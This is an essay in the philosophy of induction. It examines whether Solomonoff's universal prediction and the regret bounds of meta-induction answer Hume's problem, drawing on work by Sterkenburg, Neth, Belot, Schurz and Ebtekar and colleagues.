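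When the data contain more than ravens, seeing a black raven sometimes lowers the Solomonoff predictor's probability that all ravens are black, as Leike and Hutter prove in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*. On any computable sequence that fits the law, this happens infinitely often with the unnormalised prior, but only finitely often with the normalised one. They fault the criterion rather than the predictor. The criterion holds that a black raven is always evidence for the law. An older example from the statistician I. J. Good, which Rathmanner and Hutter retell, supports their view. In it, the world contains a million other birds and either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,001 ravens, one of them white. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the world with the white raven, so somebody who began at 50% for "all ravens are black" should drop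 to about 9% after picking one.

The confirmation argument shows that a universal mixture can learn a law that Laplace's rule can't, but it gives much weaker support for expecting the law to hold. The two methods that gave 0.1% and 99.9% used the same thousand ravens and the same updating rule, so their results differed only because of their starting weights. As with grue, the data also can't rule out a later change. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n 1s the probability of a 0 is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, up to a constant factor. It is therefore higher after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because a million is the simpler number, though it is negligible in both cases. If "1s until step 10¹⁰⁰, then 0s" takes 30 more bits to write than "always 1", its weight will be about a billionth as large, and no data anyone will ever collect can change that ratio.

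### Whether nature is computable

The case for reliability depends on the world's probabilities being computable. Philosophers call a claim of this sort a physical Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) can work out whatever a person can by following a fixed procedure. The physical version is about nature, and it doesn't follow from the original.

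Rathmanner and Hutter move quickly from precise description to computability. They argue that scientists' models consist of precise rules and that a program can follow precise rules. They also quote John von Neumann's remark that if someone tells him precisely what a machine cannot do, he can build a machine that does it, though they admit this isn't quite correct mathematically. The exceptions matter here because they include tasks that can be described precisely but that no machine can carry out, such as deciding, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

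Ordinary randomness is compatible with the thesis because only the source of the data has to be computable, not the data. A fair coin is a computable source, even though almost every endless record of its tosses is incomputable. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, and far more possible records. A radioactive atom is also a computable source if a program can calculate its chance of decaying in the next minute. Rathmanner and Hutter treat quantum mechanics this way, as a computation with access to truly random input.

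A real counterexample would need probabilities that no program can calculate. Even then, the universal mixture would predict some sequences well that no program can print. One such sequence has 1 as its nth symbol if the nth program eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. The number of 1s among the first million symbols takes at most 20 bits to write. Given that number, a program can recover all million symbols by running the first million programs side by side until that many have stopped, then writing 1 for those and 0 for the rest. So a short program can print those million symbols, and by domination the mixture's total loss on them is at most that program's length in bits.

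Suppose a coin lands heads with an incomputable probability. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that Laplace's rule, a very simple program, learns the bias of any such coin, and the universal mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the rule's complexity. The total error is no longer finite, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of tosses. In general, if some computable predictor does well on a source, the universal mixture does too, even if the source is incomputable.

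The harmful case is a sequence built against the predictor so that its loss is at least one bit at every step. That sequence is incomputable because the predictor is. Defenders can exclude such sequences by assuming that some computable predictor would succeed, which doesn't require all of nature to be computable. This weaker assumption is easier to believe, but the guarantee then holds only if success is possible, which makes it closer to a guarantee of optimality than of reliability.

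In a line that Sterkenburg quotes, the statistician Mark Schervish objected in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Weather, unlike a statistician's forecast, doesn't have to be calculated. Sterkenburg concludes that the physical thesis is an inductive assumption that is hard to evaluate.

The assumption that the data come from a computable source is hard to evaluate, partly because no finite record could refute it. Any finite record is the output of some program, if only one that stores the whole record. For the same reason, computability alone guarantees very little over a human lifetime. Consider a record of 10,000 mornings with no pattern. A program of roughly 10,000 bits can store it, so the limit on universal induction's total squared error is about 6,930. A forecaster who gives a probability of ½ every morning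 has a total squared error of 5,000, which is already below that limit. The limit is useful only if the shortest program that produces the record is much shorter than the record itself.

The defenders' case therefore depends on the world being simple enough, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it is. They point out that compression programs that look for self-repeating patterns work especially well on photographs of natural scenery, and that petals and leaves often follow simple numerical rules. They add that every physical system we know of is computable. This is good evidence by ordinary scientific standards, but it is also an inference from the systems people have examined to the ones they haven't.

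### Li and Vitányi's reading of Hume

Whether universal induction solves Hume's problem depends on how one defines the problem. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Li and Vitányi present Hume as arguing that people can reach conclusions only from known data and methods, so the conclusions are already contained in the starting point and "the only form of induction possible is deduction". Philosophers have tried to avoid this conclusion with Bayes's rule, they continue, but then have to explain where the prior weights come from. Universal induction offers a way to choose those weights.

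In the post *Li and Vitanyi's bad scholarship*, a forum user, Alanf, complains that Hume did not say this, and quotes a long extract from the *Enquiry* alongside the passage. The complaint is right on the main point. Hume insists in the extract that someone who infers that certain qualities will always go with certain powers, because they always have, is "not guilty of a tautology". The conclusion goes beyond the premise, so he asks what supports it. A charitable reader could take Li and Vitányi to mean that only deduction would satisfy Hume. That roughly matches the demonstrative half of his argument but leaves out the other half, where he says that an appeal to experience assumes what it is meant to prove.

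Alanf also overstates Li and Vitányi's claim. He says they claim that Solomonoff induction solves the problem of induction, but the sentence Sterkenburg quotes says only that it may. He also takes Hume to show that conclusions about the future are illogical, although Hume says in the same extract that he is satisfied with them in practice and wants to learn their foundation. The textbook lists Karl Popper among those with unsatisfactory solutions. Alanf has a fair point about this if the problem is where priors come from, since Popper denied that people make inductive inferences at all. One commenter suggests that an editing slip confused that problem with the problem of induction. As another commenter suggests, a poor summary of Hume couldn't refute Solomonoff's method.

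The omission affects how much the method seems to achieve, because a universal prior would resolve Hume's difficulty only if the difficulty were a missing prior. Hume would ask what supports the claim that the symbols nobody has seen yet come from a fairly simple computable source. Rathmanner and Hutter report his argument that justifying induction by experience is circular. Yet they defend the preference for simplicity and structure against the charge that it is arbitrary by saying that such assumptions generally perform well in practice, which is an argument from experience.

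## The view that the theorems only move Hume's problem

A philosopher can accept every theorem about universal induction and still deny that any of them gives a reason to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish. On this view, the theorems justify predictions only given an assumption about where the data come from, and Hume's problem then applies to that assumption. Sterkenburg, citing Simon Huttegger, calls the general position the "Bayesian establishment view" and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. A Bayesian, in this sense, holds that a rational person's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and must change by conditionalisation: after learning E, her new probability for H equals her old probability for H given E. Rationality doesn't dictate her starting probabilities, which express her inductive assumptions. Nothing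 justifies those assumptions absolutely, so any justification for what she infers is conditional on them.

### The "if" in the error bound

Solomonoff's error bound is a conditional statement. If a computable source generates the data, then the expected total squared error is finite. The proof uses no observations, so it is a demonstration in Hume's sense, but Hume never denied that people can demonstrate conditionals. Euclid, for example, proves that if a flat figure is a triangle, its angles add up to two right angles, but a surveyor still has to find out whether a field is a triangle.

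Hume denied that anyone can demonstrate how nature will go on. The error bound assumes something of that kind, and denying the assumption involves no contradiction. Like Hume's trees that flourish in December, the sequence built to give the universal mixture a loss of at least one bit at every step is conceivable, though nobody expects to meet it. The theorem and Hume's argument are therefore compatible.

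The theorem replaces Hume's uniformity principle with a much weaker premise, that the data come from a computable source, which could be a timetable that changes. But its conclusion is weaker too. Hume's eater wanted to know whether the next loaf would nourish her, and the theorem only limits her total error, without showing when the errors will occur. To conclude that tomorrow's bus will probably come at 8:10, the commuter has to bring back the uniformity principle by assuming that the old timetable is more likely to continue than to end tonight.

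Henderson pointed to a possible gap in Hume's argument, which is that somebody might be able to prove that the next loaf will very probably nourish. The theorem's phrase "with probability 1" does not provide such a proof, because it refers to the probability that μ assigns, which assumes that μ generates the data. An unconditional probability would have to include the probability that some source in the class is the true one, which can only come from a prior. The universal mixture gives its own class a probability of 1, but Hume would ask what justifies that assignment.

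Universalists answer that the premise is too weak to worry about, and Sterkenburg replies that it is still a restriction. He is logically right, but the commuter has less reason to doubt the premise than to doubt that the source is simple enough for the bound to help her.

### Howson's comparison with deduction

Colin Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000) presents the conditional character of induction as a solution. De Canson (2025) reconstructs his reasoning in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*. People use deductive logic to work out what follows from their premises, and they don't complain that it fails to supply true ones. Howson thinks inductive logic works the same way. Its premises are a person's prior probabilities, and its conclusions are her probabilities after seeing the evidence. He thinks that "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments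 out", where a synthetic judgment is one whose truth depends on how the world is.

Howson answers whether a person has reasoned well from her starting point, but not whether the belief she ends up with is justified. People usually ask these two questions together. Someone who begins with even odds that every loaf after the 300th is poisonous, and who updates correctly, will be terrified to eat the 301st, and by Howson's logic she has reasoned without error. BonJour's demand for a reason to think the conclusion likely to be true is about justification, and so is the commuter's question about trust.

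De Canson objects that the account fails even by its own standards. It needs a justification for conditionalisation that doesn't depend on any justification for the priors, and she argues that there isn't one. Bayesians would then have to give up either conditionalisation or Howson's picture of induction. The commuter's case suggests why it is hard to justify conditionalisation without justifying the priors. On morning 301 the bus is late, and conditionalisation requires her to adopt the probability she assigned yesterday to a new timetable conditional on a late bus. If nothing supported that number yesterday, it isn't obvious why she should use it today rather than start afresh with some other coherent set of probabilities.

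Sterkenburg mentions this criticism but sets it aside, because his own argument needs only the claim that no prior is universal. Universalists can also give an answer that Howson can't, which is that the regret bound protects anyone who conditionalises on a mixture. This is a reason to conditionalise that doesn't depend on consistency. But the size of the bound depends on the weight the prior gives the rival.

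### Nineteen points and three observations

The 19-point puzzle from Ebtekar and colleagues shows why data can't supply the missing premise. After we observe that the function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, each of the other sixteen inputs could still have any of 19 values, regardless of the others, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data. Any guess about the value at 0 is right for 19¹⁵ of them, since the fifteen other inputs remain free, and wrong for 18 times as many. This is true of any prediction method, because it receives the same three observations whichever of these functions is the real one.

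Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems. A method that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities for all 19¹⁹ functions still gives each possible value at 0 a probability of 1/19 after the three observations. Testing guesses on held-out data doesn't help either. If a statistician draws functions at random until one passes the test, its values at untested inputs are as random as before.

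The obvious rule is f₁(x) = x. But the rule

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits equally well, since the added product is zero at each observed point. With arithmetic that wraps round at 19, as a clock's does at 12, f₂ maps 0 to 9. Statistical learning theory advises choosing from a small class of functions, because a good fit is then less likely to be luck. The straight lines form such a class, with 19² = 361 members. The functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, where a and b can vary, also number 361, and f₂ is one of them. Most readers will feel that somebody tailored the second class to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what makes it feel that way, and answer that without a prior preference for straight lines the two cases are symmetrical.

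The 19-point paper proves that we can't defend simplicity by pointing out that straight lines have worked before. Hutter co-wrote that paper, though he and Rathmanner have also defended simplicity in this way. Suppose a person has solved a thousand such puzzles, seen the whole function each time, and found f(x) = x in all of them. If we number the 19¹⁹ possible functions, her history is itself a function from the number of the puzzle to the number of its answer, with a thousand values observed and the next one unknown. The same counting applies, so equal numbers of possible histories continue with each of the 19¹⁹ functions.

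A toy model in the same paper shows that evolution can't get round the count. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function, fixed from birth, and survives a day only if it gives the right answer, f₁(x), to that day's input. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common at the start, one in 19 of the creatures that survive those days also survives day four, which is no better than chance. If simple functions were more common at the start, a larger share survives. Selection can strengthen a bias towards the right functions, but the population must have that bias to begin with.

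Universalists fairly object that when people use such results, they count functions equally, which amounts to treating the world as a fair coin, and nobody believes that. But the conditional view only requires us to accept that something other than the data must break the tie. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and propose to break it in favour of accessible rules, meaning those that a short program can reach from the information already at hand. They point out that a program that settles on f₁ after one observation is easy to write, whereas one that settled on f₂ before receiving all three observations would have to contain information equivalent to the missing ones. That explains why f₂ feels tailored, but it isn't evidence that nature is more likely to follow f₁, and they grant that their predictor might be inaccurate.

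### The sequence that defeats a given predictor

Most of the 19¹⁹ functions have no pattern, and a universalist could reasonably say that failing on those doesn't matter. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument avoids this reply because it needs only computable sequences. Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who, as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Universal Prediction*, thought that a machine could often calculate how strongly observations support a hypothesis, even if no machine could invent scientific theories. Putnam required any such method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

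Take any computable predictor and build a sequence against it in the way Leike describes: whenever the predictor gives a 1 a probability below ½, write a 1, and otherwise write a 0. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step and never converges. And because a program can run the predictor, a program can carry out the whole recipe, so the sequence is computable. (If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, it can work to within 0.01. The symbol that comes then never had a probability above 0.51, which still costs at least 0.97 bits.)

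The recipe defeats Laplace's rule of succession with 010101…, a sequence whose pattern is obvious. Before any data, the rule gives a 1 probability 1/2, so the recipe writes 0. After 0, the rule gives a 1 probability 1/3, so the recipe writes 1. After 01, the probability is 1/2 again, so the next symbol is 0, and after 010 it is 2/5, so the next symbol is 1.

One could repair the rule by mixing it half and half with a source that always produces 010101…, and it would then learn that sequence with a loss of about one bit. The repaired predictor is still computable, so the recipe produces a new sequence that defeats it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that systematically adding such patches makes the predictor far slower and never removes the problem.

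The universal mixture predicts all of these sequences. The program for each one consists of the defeated predictor's program and a few extra instructions, so the mixture's total loss on the sequence is at most about the length of that program in bits. The mixture can do this only because it is not computable. If it were, the recipe would produce a computable sequence on which it lost a bit at every step, and domination rules that out. Putnam's argument therefore does not refute Solomonoff's theorem, but the theorem applies to a predictor that nobody can run. Anyone who uses a predictor that can be run has to assume more than that the source is computable.

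How much more we must assume depends on the predictor. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule could easily occur. A predictor that can learn every pattern produced by a short, fast program fails only on sequences that no such program produces. To produce one, a process would have to do something like run the predictor and then do the opposite. A competing trader with a copy of the forecasting software might do that, though the weather presumably doesn't. This defence of powerful predictors is sensible, but it relies on a belief about how processes like the weather behave.

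### Choosing the computer

Moving from one universal computer to another changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* why this change can still matter. After ten 0s, most people expect another 0, and in an ordinary programming language a program for endless 0s is shorter than one for ten 0s followed by endless 1s. However, which program is shorter depends on the language. Neth calls ordinary universal computers "natural" and contrasts them with "gruesome" ones, named after Goodman's grue, for which the second program is shorter.

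A gruesome computer is easy to design. It first reads ten bits. If all ten are 1s, it runs whatever follows exactly as an ordinary computer would. Otherwise it prints ten 0s and then 1s forever. It is universal because it can run any ordinary program with ten 1s added to the front. If its input comes from coin tosses, it prints ten 0s and then 1s forever with probability at least 1,023/1,024, so after ten 0s its Solomonoff predictor gives a probability above 0.999 that the next bit is a 1. The same construction works for any other finite record and any other continuation. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a general result that one can obtain any probability distribution over strings of a fixed length by choosing a suitable computer.

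Universalists reply that the mistake is limited and temporary. If the eleventh symbol is a 0, the gruesome predictor loses at least ten bits on it, but that symbol rules out the odd sequence, and the predictor agrees with the ordinary one from then on. On endless 0s its total extra loss is exactly ten bits. More generally, any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies once both are normalised. Each prior then assigns probability 1 to their probabilities for the whole future converging. Neth calls this the convergence reply. On some sequences of probability zero, the predictions never converge.

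The user could not have detected the problem from the first ten symbols, and the designer could as easily have used a million symbols and a penalty of a thousand bits. Sterkenburg explains the difficulty by the order of the choices. If two computers are fixed first and the sequence then grows, the difference between the complexities they assign to it, divided by its length, shrinks to zero, but if the sequence is fixed first, the computers can be chosen to make the difference as large as one likes. A person's data are always finite, so for any record she ever has, some universal computers would have misled her throughout.

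Ebtekar and colleagues propose instead to give the computer access to everything its user already knows. They imagine an AI program that works through a command line connected to local storage and the internet. A short command can then fetch any known programming language, so the initial choice of computer hardly matters. This deals with the worry that one has overlooked a better language that was already available. But people kept the languages now on the internet because they had been useful, so the argument about a thousand solved puzzles applies to those languages too.

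### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the Solomonoff prior is arbitrary, and universalists reply that all Solomonoff priors converge. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and universalists reply that people can use computable approximations, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that each reply undermines the other.

Any approximation that people can use must be a computable source. By Putnam's argument, it gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may give zero to different ones. Neither approximation then has to dominate the other, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees that they will agree. Neth draws on a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. When one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the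 two becoming polarised, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event approaches 1 as both see the same data.

Two very simple predictors show how this happens. One treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin, and the other is an equal mixture of that coin and "always 1", where 1 means that a loaf nourishes. If every loaf nourishes, the mixture's probability that all later loaves will nourish approaches one as more loaves are observed, while the coin's stays at zero.

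So a universalist who recommends approximations can't promise that the effect of a gruesome choice of computer will disappear as data accumulate, while one who insists on convergence has to recommend a predictor that no person or machine can use. Neth considers avoiding this dilemma by accepting only approximations that rule out the same events. These would agree in the long run, but they would also exclude some computable sequences from the start, which universal induction was supposed to avoid.

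An anonymous referee suggested another solution, that a person's real probabilities might be Solomonoff's and the approximation only her tool for calculating them, just as someone who wants π might use a calculator that shows ten digits. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could have an incomputable prior, but doubts that a physical creature can. Sterkenburg raises a related practical difficulty. The running estimates of a Solomonoff prediction eventually settle, but the forecaster has to decide when to stop waiting. If a program can make that decision, the result is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it; otherwise, she has no usable procedure.

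The universalist can still reply that, for any stretch of data, a long enough computation brings the estimate as close to the ideal as one likes. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" in this sense. Sterkenburg's stronger objection is that this standard excludes no computable predictor, because one can always choose a universal computer and a time limit that make the predictor count as an approximation. To prefer one approximation to another, a person needs some view about which patterns to expect, so she must again choose inductive assumptions.

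### Certainty about one's own success

The last complaint comes from *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013), which argues that results about convergence to the truth count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) For any hypothesis about an infinite sequence, there may be sequences on which a Bayesian's probability for it never approaches the truth. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* calls these the failure set. Every Bayesian gives her own failure set a probability of zero, even if it looks large by some other standard.

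Suppose a Bayesian is considering the hypothesis that from some point on every symbol will be 0. She gives half her prior to a fair coin and half to a source that behaves like a fair coin but has a one-in-ten chance, before each symbol, of switching to 0s forever. After 50 mixed symbols ending in a 1, her probability for the hypothesis is about 0.5%. If 20 zeros follow, it rises to about 99.9%, and a single 1 then lowers it to less than 0.1%. Someone who controlled the sequence could make her nearly certain of a falsehood over and over, without end, by making each run of 0s a little longer than the last. Yet at every stage she is sure that her opinion will eventually settle on the truth.

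Sequences like this are also, in one sense, typical. Belot shows that Bayesians who are open-minded in a certain appealing way fail to converge on typical sequences. *Pride and Probability* (2024) stresses that "typical" here is a topological notion, meaning that the exceptions form a topologically small set. Roughly, a set of sequences is small in this sense if it is a countable union of sets so sparse that any finite beginning can be extended to a longer one with no continuation in the set. The universal mixture is vulnerable in the same way, since no finite record makes it rule out either endless 0s or a return to coin tosses. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) examines cases that can be worse than endless wavering, in which the probability of a false hypothesis approaches 1.

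One reply is that topological typicality is a poor guide to what will happen. With probability 1, a fair coin produces a sequence in which the long-run share of 1s is one half. Yet the set of such sequences is topologically small, because one can follow any beginning with a run of 1s long enough to push the share close to 1, then a run of 0s long enough to push it close to 0, and so on. Nobody thinks it arrogant to expect a fair coin to come up heads about half the time. The size of the problem also depends on the questions being asked. *Pride and Probability* identifies several classes of questions on which convergence is topologically typical, but proves that every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which it isn't.

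Adam Elga gives a different reply in *Bayesian Humility* (2016). The convergence theorems assume countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some Bayesians, including de Finetti, don't accept this rule as a requirement of rationality. Elga argues that Belot's charge doesn't apply to them, because they are free to doubt that their opinions will converge. He adds that dropping the rule doesn't make Bayesianism any more subjective.

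A universalist who followed Elga in giving up countable additivity would lose the Blackwell–Dubins theorem and the claim that errors vanish with probability 1. She would keep the regret bound, which concerns only finite strings, and Solomonoff's limit on expected error, if she stated it for the first n symbols, for every n. Neither needs countable additivity, so she could accept both while admitting that she may never converge on the truth. To conclude anything about her errors from Solomonoff's limit, she would still need to assume that a computable source generates the data.

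## The view that universal induction is the best method available

The regret bound holds on every sequence, so people can rely on it without knowing where the data come from. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to justify induction from this fact alone. They claim that no other method people could use would do much better, whatever the data turn out to be, but they don't claim that induction will succeed.

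### Reichenbach's straight rule

Hans Reichenbach's "straight rule" estimates how often something will happen in the long run by how often it has happened so far. If 290 of the first 300 buses came early, the estimate is 290/300. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* reconstructs Reichenbach's argument for the rule. If the share of early buses settles on a limit as the mornings go by, the rule's estimates settle on the same limit. If the share has no limit, no method can find one. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

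But a sequence with no such limit can still be easy to predict, as the critic Herz pointed out in 1936. One example is a sequence of one 0, then two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on. The share of 1s swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but anyone who has noticed the doubling can predict every symbol. Finding the limit doesn't always help much with prediction either. On 010101…, the straight rule correctly arrives at one half for the share of 1s but doesn't capture the alternating pattern.

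Reichenbach's test is also too easy to pass. A rule that makes arbitrary predictions for a million mornings and then switches to the straight rule finds every limit that the straight rule finds. If this success justified a rule's predictions, it would justify any prediction about tomorrow.

Reichenbach answered Herz that a method which keeps predicting such a sequence correctly has a high success rate, and that the straight rule, applied to the method's record, predicts that the successes will continue. He didn't work the idea out, and Sterkenburg doubts that one rule could both predict events and evaluate other methods in the way Reichenbach needed.

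### Schurz's meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes object-induction, which predicts events from past events, from meta-induction, which combines the forecasts of other methods and gives more weight to those that have done better. In each round of Schurz's game, the meta-inductivist sees the forecasts of K methods and announces her own before the event happens. Any sequence of events is allowed, even one chosen by an opponent who knows her method.

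A forecaster who copies whichever method has been most successful so far can do badly, because an opponent who chooses the data can make each leading method fail as soon as she copies it. If she has to guess 0 or 1, no strategy protects her from such an opponent, who can always pick the symbol she did not guess. She is then wrong every time, but if one of her methods always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, one of them is right at least half the time.

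Averaging the advisers' forecasts solves this problem for the meta-inductivist, if forecasts can be numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is convex. (A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average loss of the individual forecasts.) Schurz's method weights each adviser by how much better it has done than the meta-inductivist, and ignores those that have done no better. If she has a finite number K of advisers and every loss lies between 0 and 1, her average loss over n rounds exceeds the best adviser's by at most √(K/n). With 1,024 advisers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 0.32, which is a weak guarantee. Sterkenburg describes a refinement that raises the differences in performance to a power, about 13 in this case, before using them as weights. This lowers the bound to about 0.06.

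Log loss is unbounded, so that theorem doesn't apply to it, but domination gives a stronger result. If she starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes's rule, her total regret is at most log₂ K bits, however long the game lasts.

None of this yet favours science over horoscopes, so Schurz adds the observation that inductive methods have so far predicted better than their rivals. The meta-inductivist therefore now gives these methods most of her weight, and if people are justified in following her, they are justified in following induction. Schurz thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the support for the weighting comes from a theorem, not from the weighting's past success.

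According to the abstract of the published version, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), the argument "comes remarkably close to its grand aim". Sterkenburg's reservations begin with the observation about science, because having the best record isn't enough. If science has 100 times the weight of each of 1,023 rivals, it still holds only 9% of the total, so the rivals together could outvote it. To hold 99%, it would need about 100,000 times the weight of each, which under log loss is a lead of about 17 bits. Sterkenburg thinks a premise of this kind may be too strong, but 17 bits is a fairly small lead. A method that assigns a probability of 0.9 to its predictions and is right nine times in ten gains about half a bit per forecast on a rival that always assigns one half, so it would build up that lead in about 32 forecasts.

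His other reservation is that the argument supports following science only for now. If astrologers began to predict better next year, the meta-inductivist would shift weight to their predictions. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies with a version of meta-induction that also aims to justify general conclusions. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, thinks the argument doesn't support following science even for now.

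In a follow-up subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that survives the addition of new methods to the pool. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* counts this among the serious challenges to Schurz's first step, along with non-convex losses. The grue problem recurs here at the level of methods, because a new method could agree with science about everything up to today and contradict it from tomorrow on. Its record would be exactly as good as that of science. If it joined the pool with the weight its record would have earned, the meta-inductivist's forecast for tomorrow would fall halfway between the two. She could keep it out or give it less weight, but past success gives her no reason to do either.

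### The information vantage point

The universal mixture includes every computable method from the start, so none has to be added later. It even includes the method that contradicts science from tomorrow on, normally with a smaller weight because its program is longer. But infinitely many methods can't all have equal positive weights, so some must have very little, and the regret bound is loose against those. A weather service's software, with its maps and past measurements, might be a billion bits long, and a regret limit of a billion bits is no reason to prefer universal induction to that software.

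Ebtekar and colleagues give the universal computer access to existing information, which they call the forecaster's vantage point. They do this to settle which computer to use, but it also helps here. The computer reads two inputs. One is a program whose bits come from coin tosses, as in the Solomonoff–Levin version. The other, q, is a store of information, such as a snapshot of the internet. M(x; q) is the probability that the output begins with x. If q contains the weather software, a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can find and run it, so the regret against the software is now at most a few hundred bits.

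A store of information is useful only if short directions lead to the relevant part. The Library of Babel in Borges's story contains every possible 410-page book, including one that lists the data the forecaster wants to predict, but directions to that book would be as long as the book itself.

Now take a rival predictor with code p. The loss of the universal predictor on data x is −log₂ M(x; q). If the computer can read p as well as q, this loss may fall, and the size of the fall is the information that p holds about x beyond what is in q. Theorem 3 of the paper states that, for every store, every rival and every finite sequence x,

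regret against the rival ≤ log₂ M(x; p, q) − log₂ M(x; q) + c,

where c depends only on the universal computer. An opponent may choose x.

The proof is short. A computer that can read p can run the rival, so M(x; p) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x. The regret is therefore at most log₂ M(x; p) − log₂ M(x; q), plus a constant. Adding and subtracting log₂ M(x; p, q) turns this into

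[log₂ M(x; p, q) − log₂ M(x; q)] − [log₂ M(x; p, q) − log₂ M(x; p)].

The part before the middle minus sign is the information about the data that p provides beyond q. The part after it is the information that q provides beyond p. This second part can't fall below zero by more than a constant, so dropping it gives the theorem. The limit is tighter if the second part is kept, because whatever the forecaster knows and the rival doesn't then lowers it.

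Suppose a rival predictor of the commuter's bus has the date of the new timetable written into its code. If her store holds nothing about the change, the date might give the rival an advantage of 20 bits. If the company has posted the date online, the advantage shrinks to the few bits needed to find the notice and act on it. The length of the rival's code no longer matters in itself, so adding a billion random digits unrelated to buses would not increase the rival's possible advantage.

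Theorem 5 limits the advantage that someone could give a rival predictor by design. If a program of r bits generates the predictor, using any number of random bits, the predictor's expected information about the data is at most about r bits beyond the store. The proof also implies that the chance of exceeding that limit by ten bits or more is at most one in 1,024. So a designer with a short procedure can get a big advantage only by luck. The researchers conclude that no realistic alternative does substantially better than the universal predictor at the same vantage point.

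### What "accessible" assumes

Theorem 3 is purely mathematical, but the conclusion about realistic alternatives includes an inductive assumption, because it depends on which predictors people can build. Ebtekar and colleagues reach this conclusion by applying the physical Church–Turing thesis to the designer of a predictor. If her brain works as a program with access to her information, and the new code she adds is short, Theorem 5 covers any predictor she designs.

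Defenders of reliability apply the same thesis to everything they want to predict, so applying it only to forecasters is a much smaller commitment. Ebtekar and colleagues defend this narrower use by saying that we can't be sure the world has any structure, but "we can understand our own predictive capabilities". Hume would still point out that this is a claim about nature, and about the future as well as the past. Someone could conceivably wake up tomorrow with true visions of the stock market. Theorem 3 would still hold, since the visions would count as information missing from the store, but it would no longer be true that no realistic rival does better. Few people will worry about this possibility, but it shows that the argument reduces the inductive assumption without removing it.

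"Accessible" is also a broad term here, because the theorem puts no limit on computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a forecaster in 1960 who lacks later telescope data and can't know the unpredictable course of later culture and politics. If she could search forever, though, she might find the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They suggest that with infinite computation perhaps even Plato could have found it. The universal predictor is a very strong competitor because it has unlimited computation, which no actual forecaster has.

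Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the universal predictor's preference for accessible rules is an inductive bias, and they defend it by pointing to its low regret.

### When all 1,024 predictors fail

Suppose the commuter uses an equally weighted mixture of 1,024 bus predictors, so that its regret against any of them is at most log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. Every predictor was fitted to the old timetable and gives an early bus a probability of 0.99 each morning, so the mixture does too. Over 300 early buses, the mixture loses about 4.3 bits in total. From morning 301 the bus is late every day. None of the predictors adapts, so each of them loses about 6.6 bits a morning, as does the mixture. After 100 late buses, the mixture has lost another 664 bits. Its regret against every predictor is still zero, so the guarantee holds even though the forecast has been badly wrong every day since the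 change.

If one of the predictors is replaced with one that gives a late bus a probability of 0.99 every morning, the pool contains a predictor that is right after the change. But by morning 300 that predictor is 1,989 bits behind the others, and it then makes up only 6.6 bits a morning. The mixture therefore keeps forecasting an early bus until about morning 600, even though its regret against each predictor, counted from the first morning, stays within 10 bits throughout.

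A universal mixture does better here because it also contains predictors that switch from one timetable to the other, so it would recover within days. It contains every computable predictor, including one that gets every morning right, even morning 301. But on the evening before, "early tomorrow" and "late tomorrow" are both simple programs, and one of them is sure to beat the mixture the next day. A 10-bit limit on regret allows a single forecast to give the actual outcome a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The claim that "no accessible method does much better" is therefore about whole records of forecasts, and it implies very little about any one morning.

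### From the best method to a belief

A person who believes a forecast of 0.99 thinks the bus will almost certainly be early. The regret theorem doesn't support that belief in the example of the 1,024 predictors. The example isn't unusual, because a comparison between methods can have the same result whether they are all good or all bad.

Optimality doesn't determine which forecast to believe. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two ways of using a long record of 0s. A "lifelong" predictor treats the record as the beginning of the sequence, and its probability that the next symbol is a 1 goes to zero as the record grows. A freshly restarted predictor puts the record in its store and begins a new sequence, and its probability of a 1 stays above a fixed positive number however long the record is. The lifelong predictor has low regret over all the data together, while the restarted one has low regret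 in each new episode but a bound on total regret that grows with the number of episodes. Each is optimal by its own standard, yet the ratio between their probabilities of a 1 grows without limit as the record gets longer.

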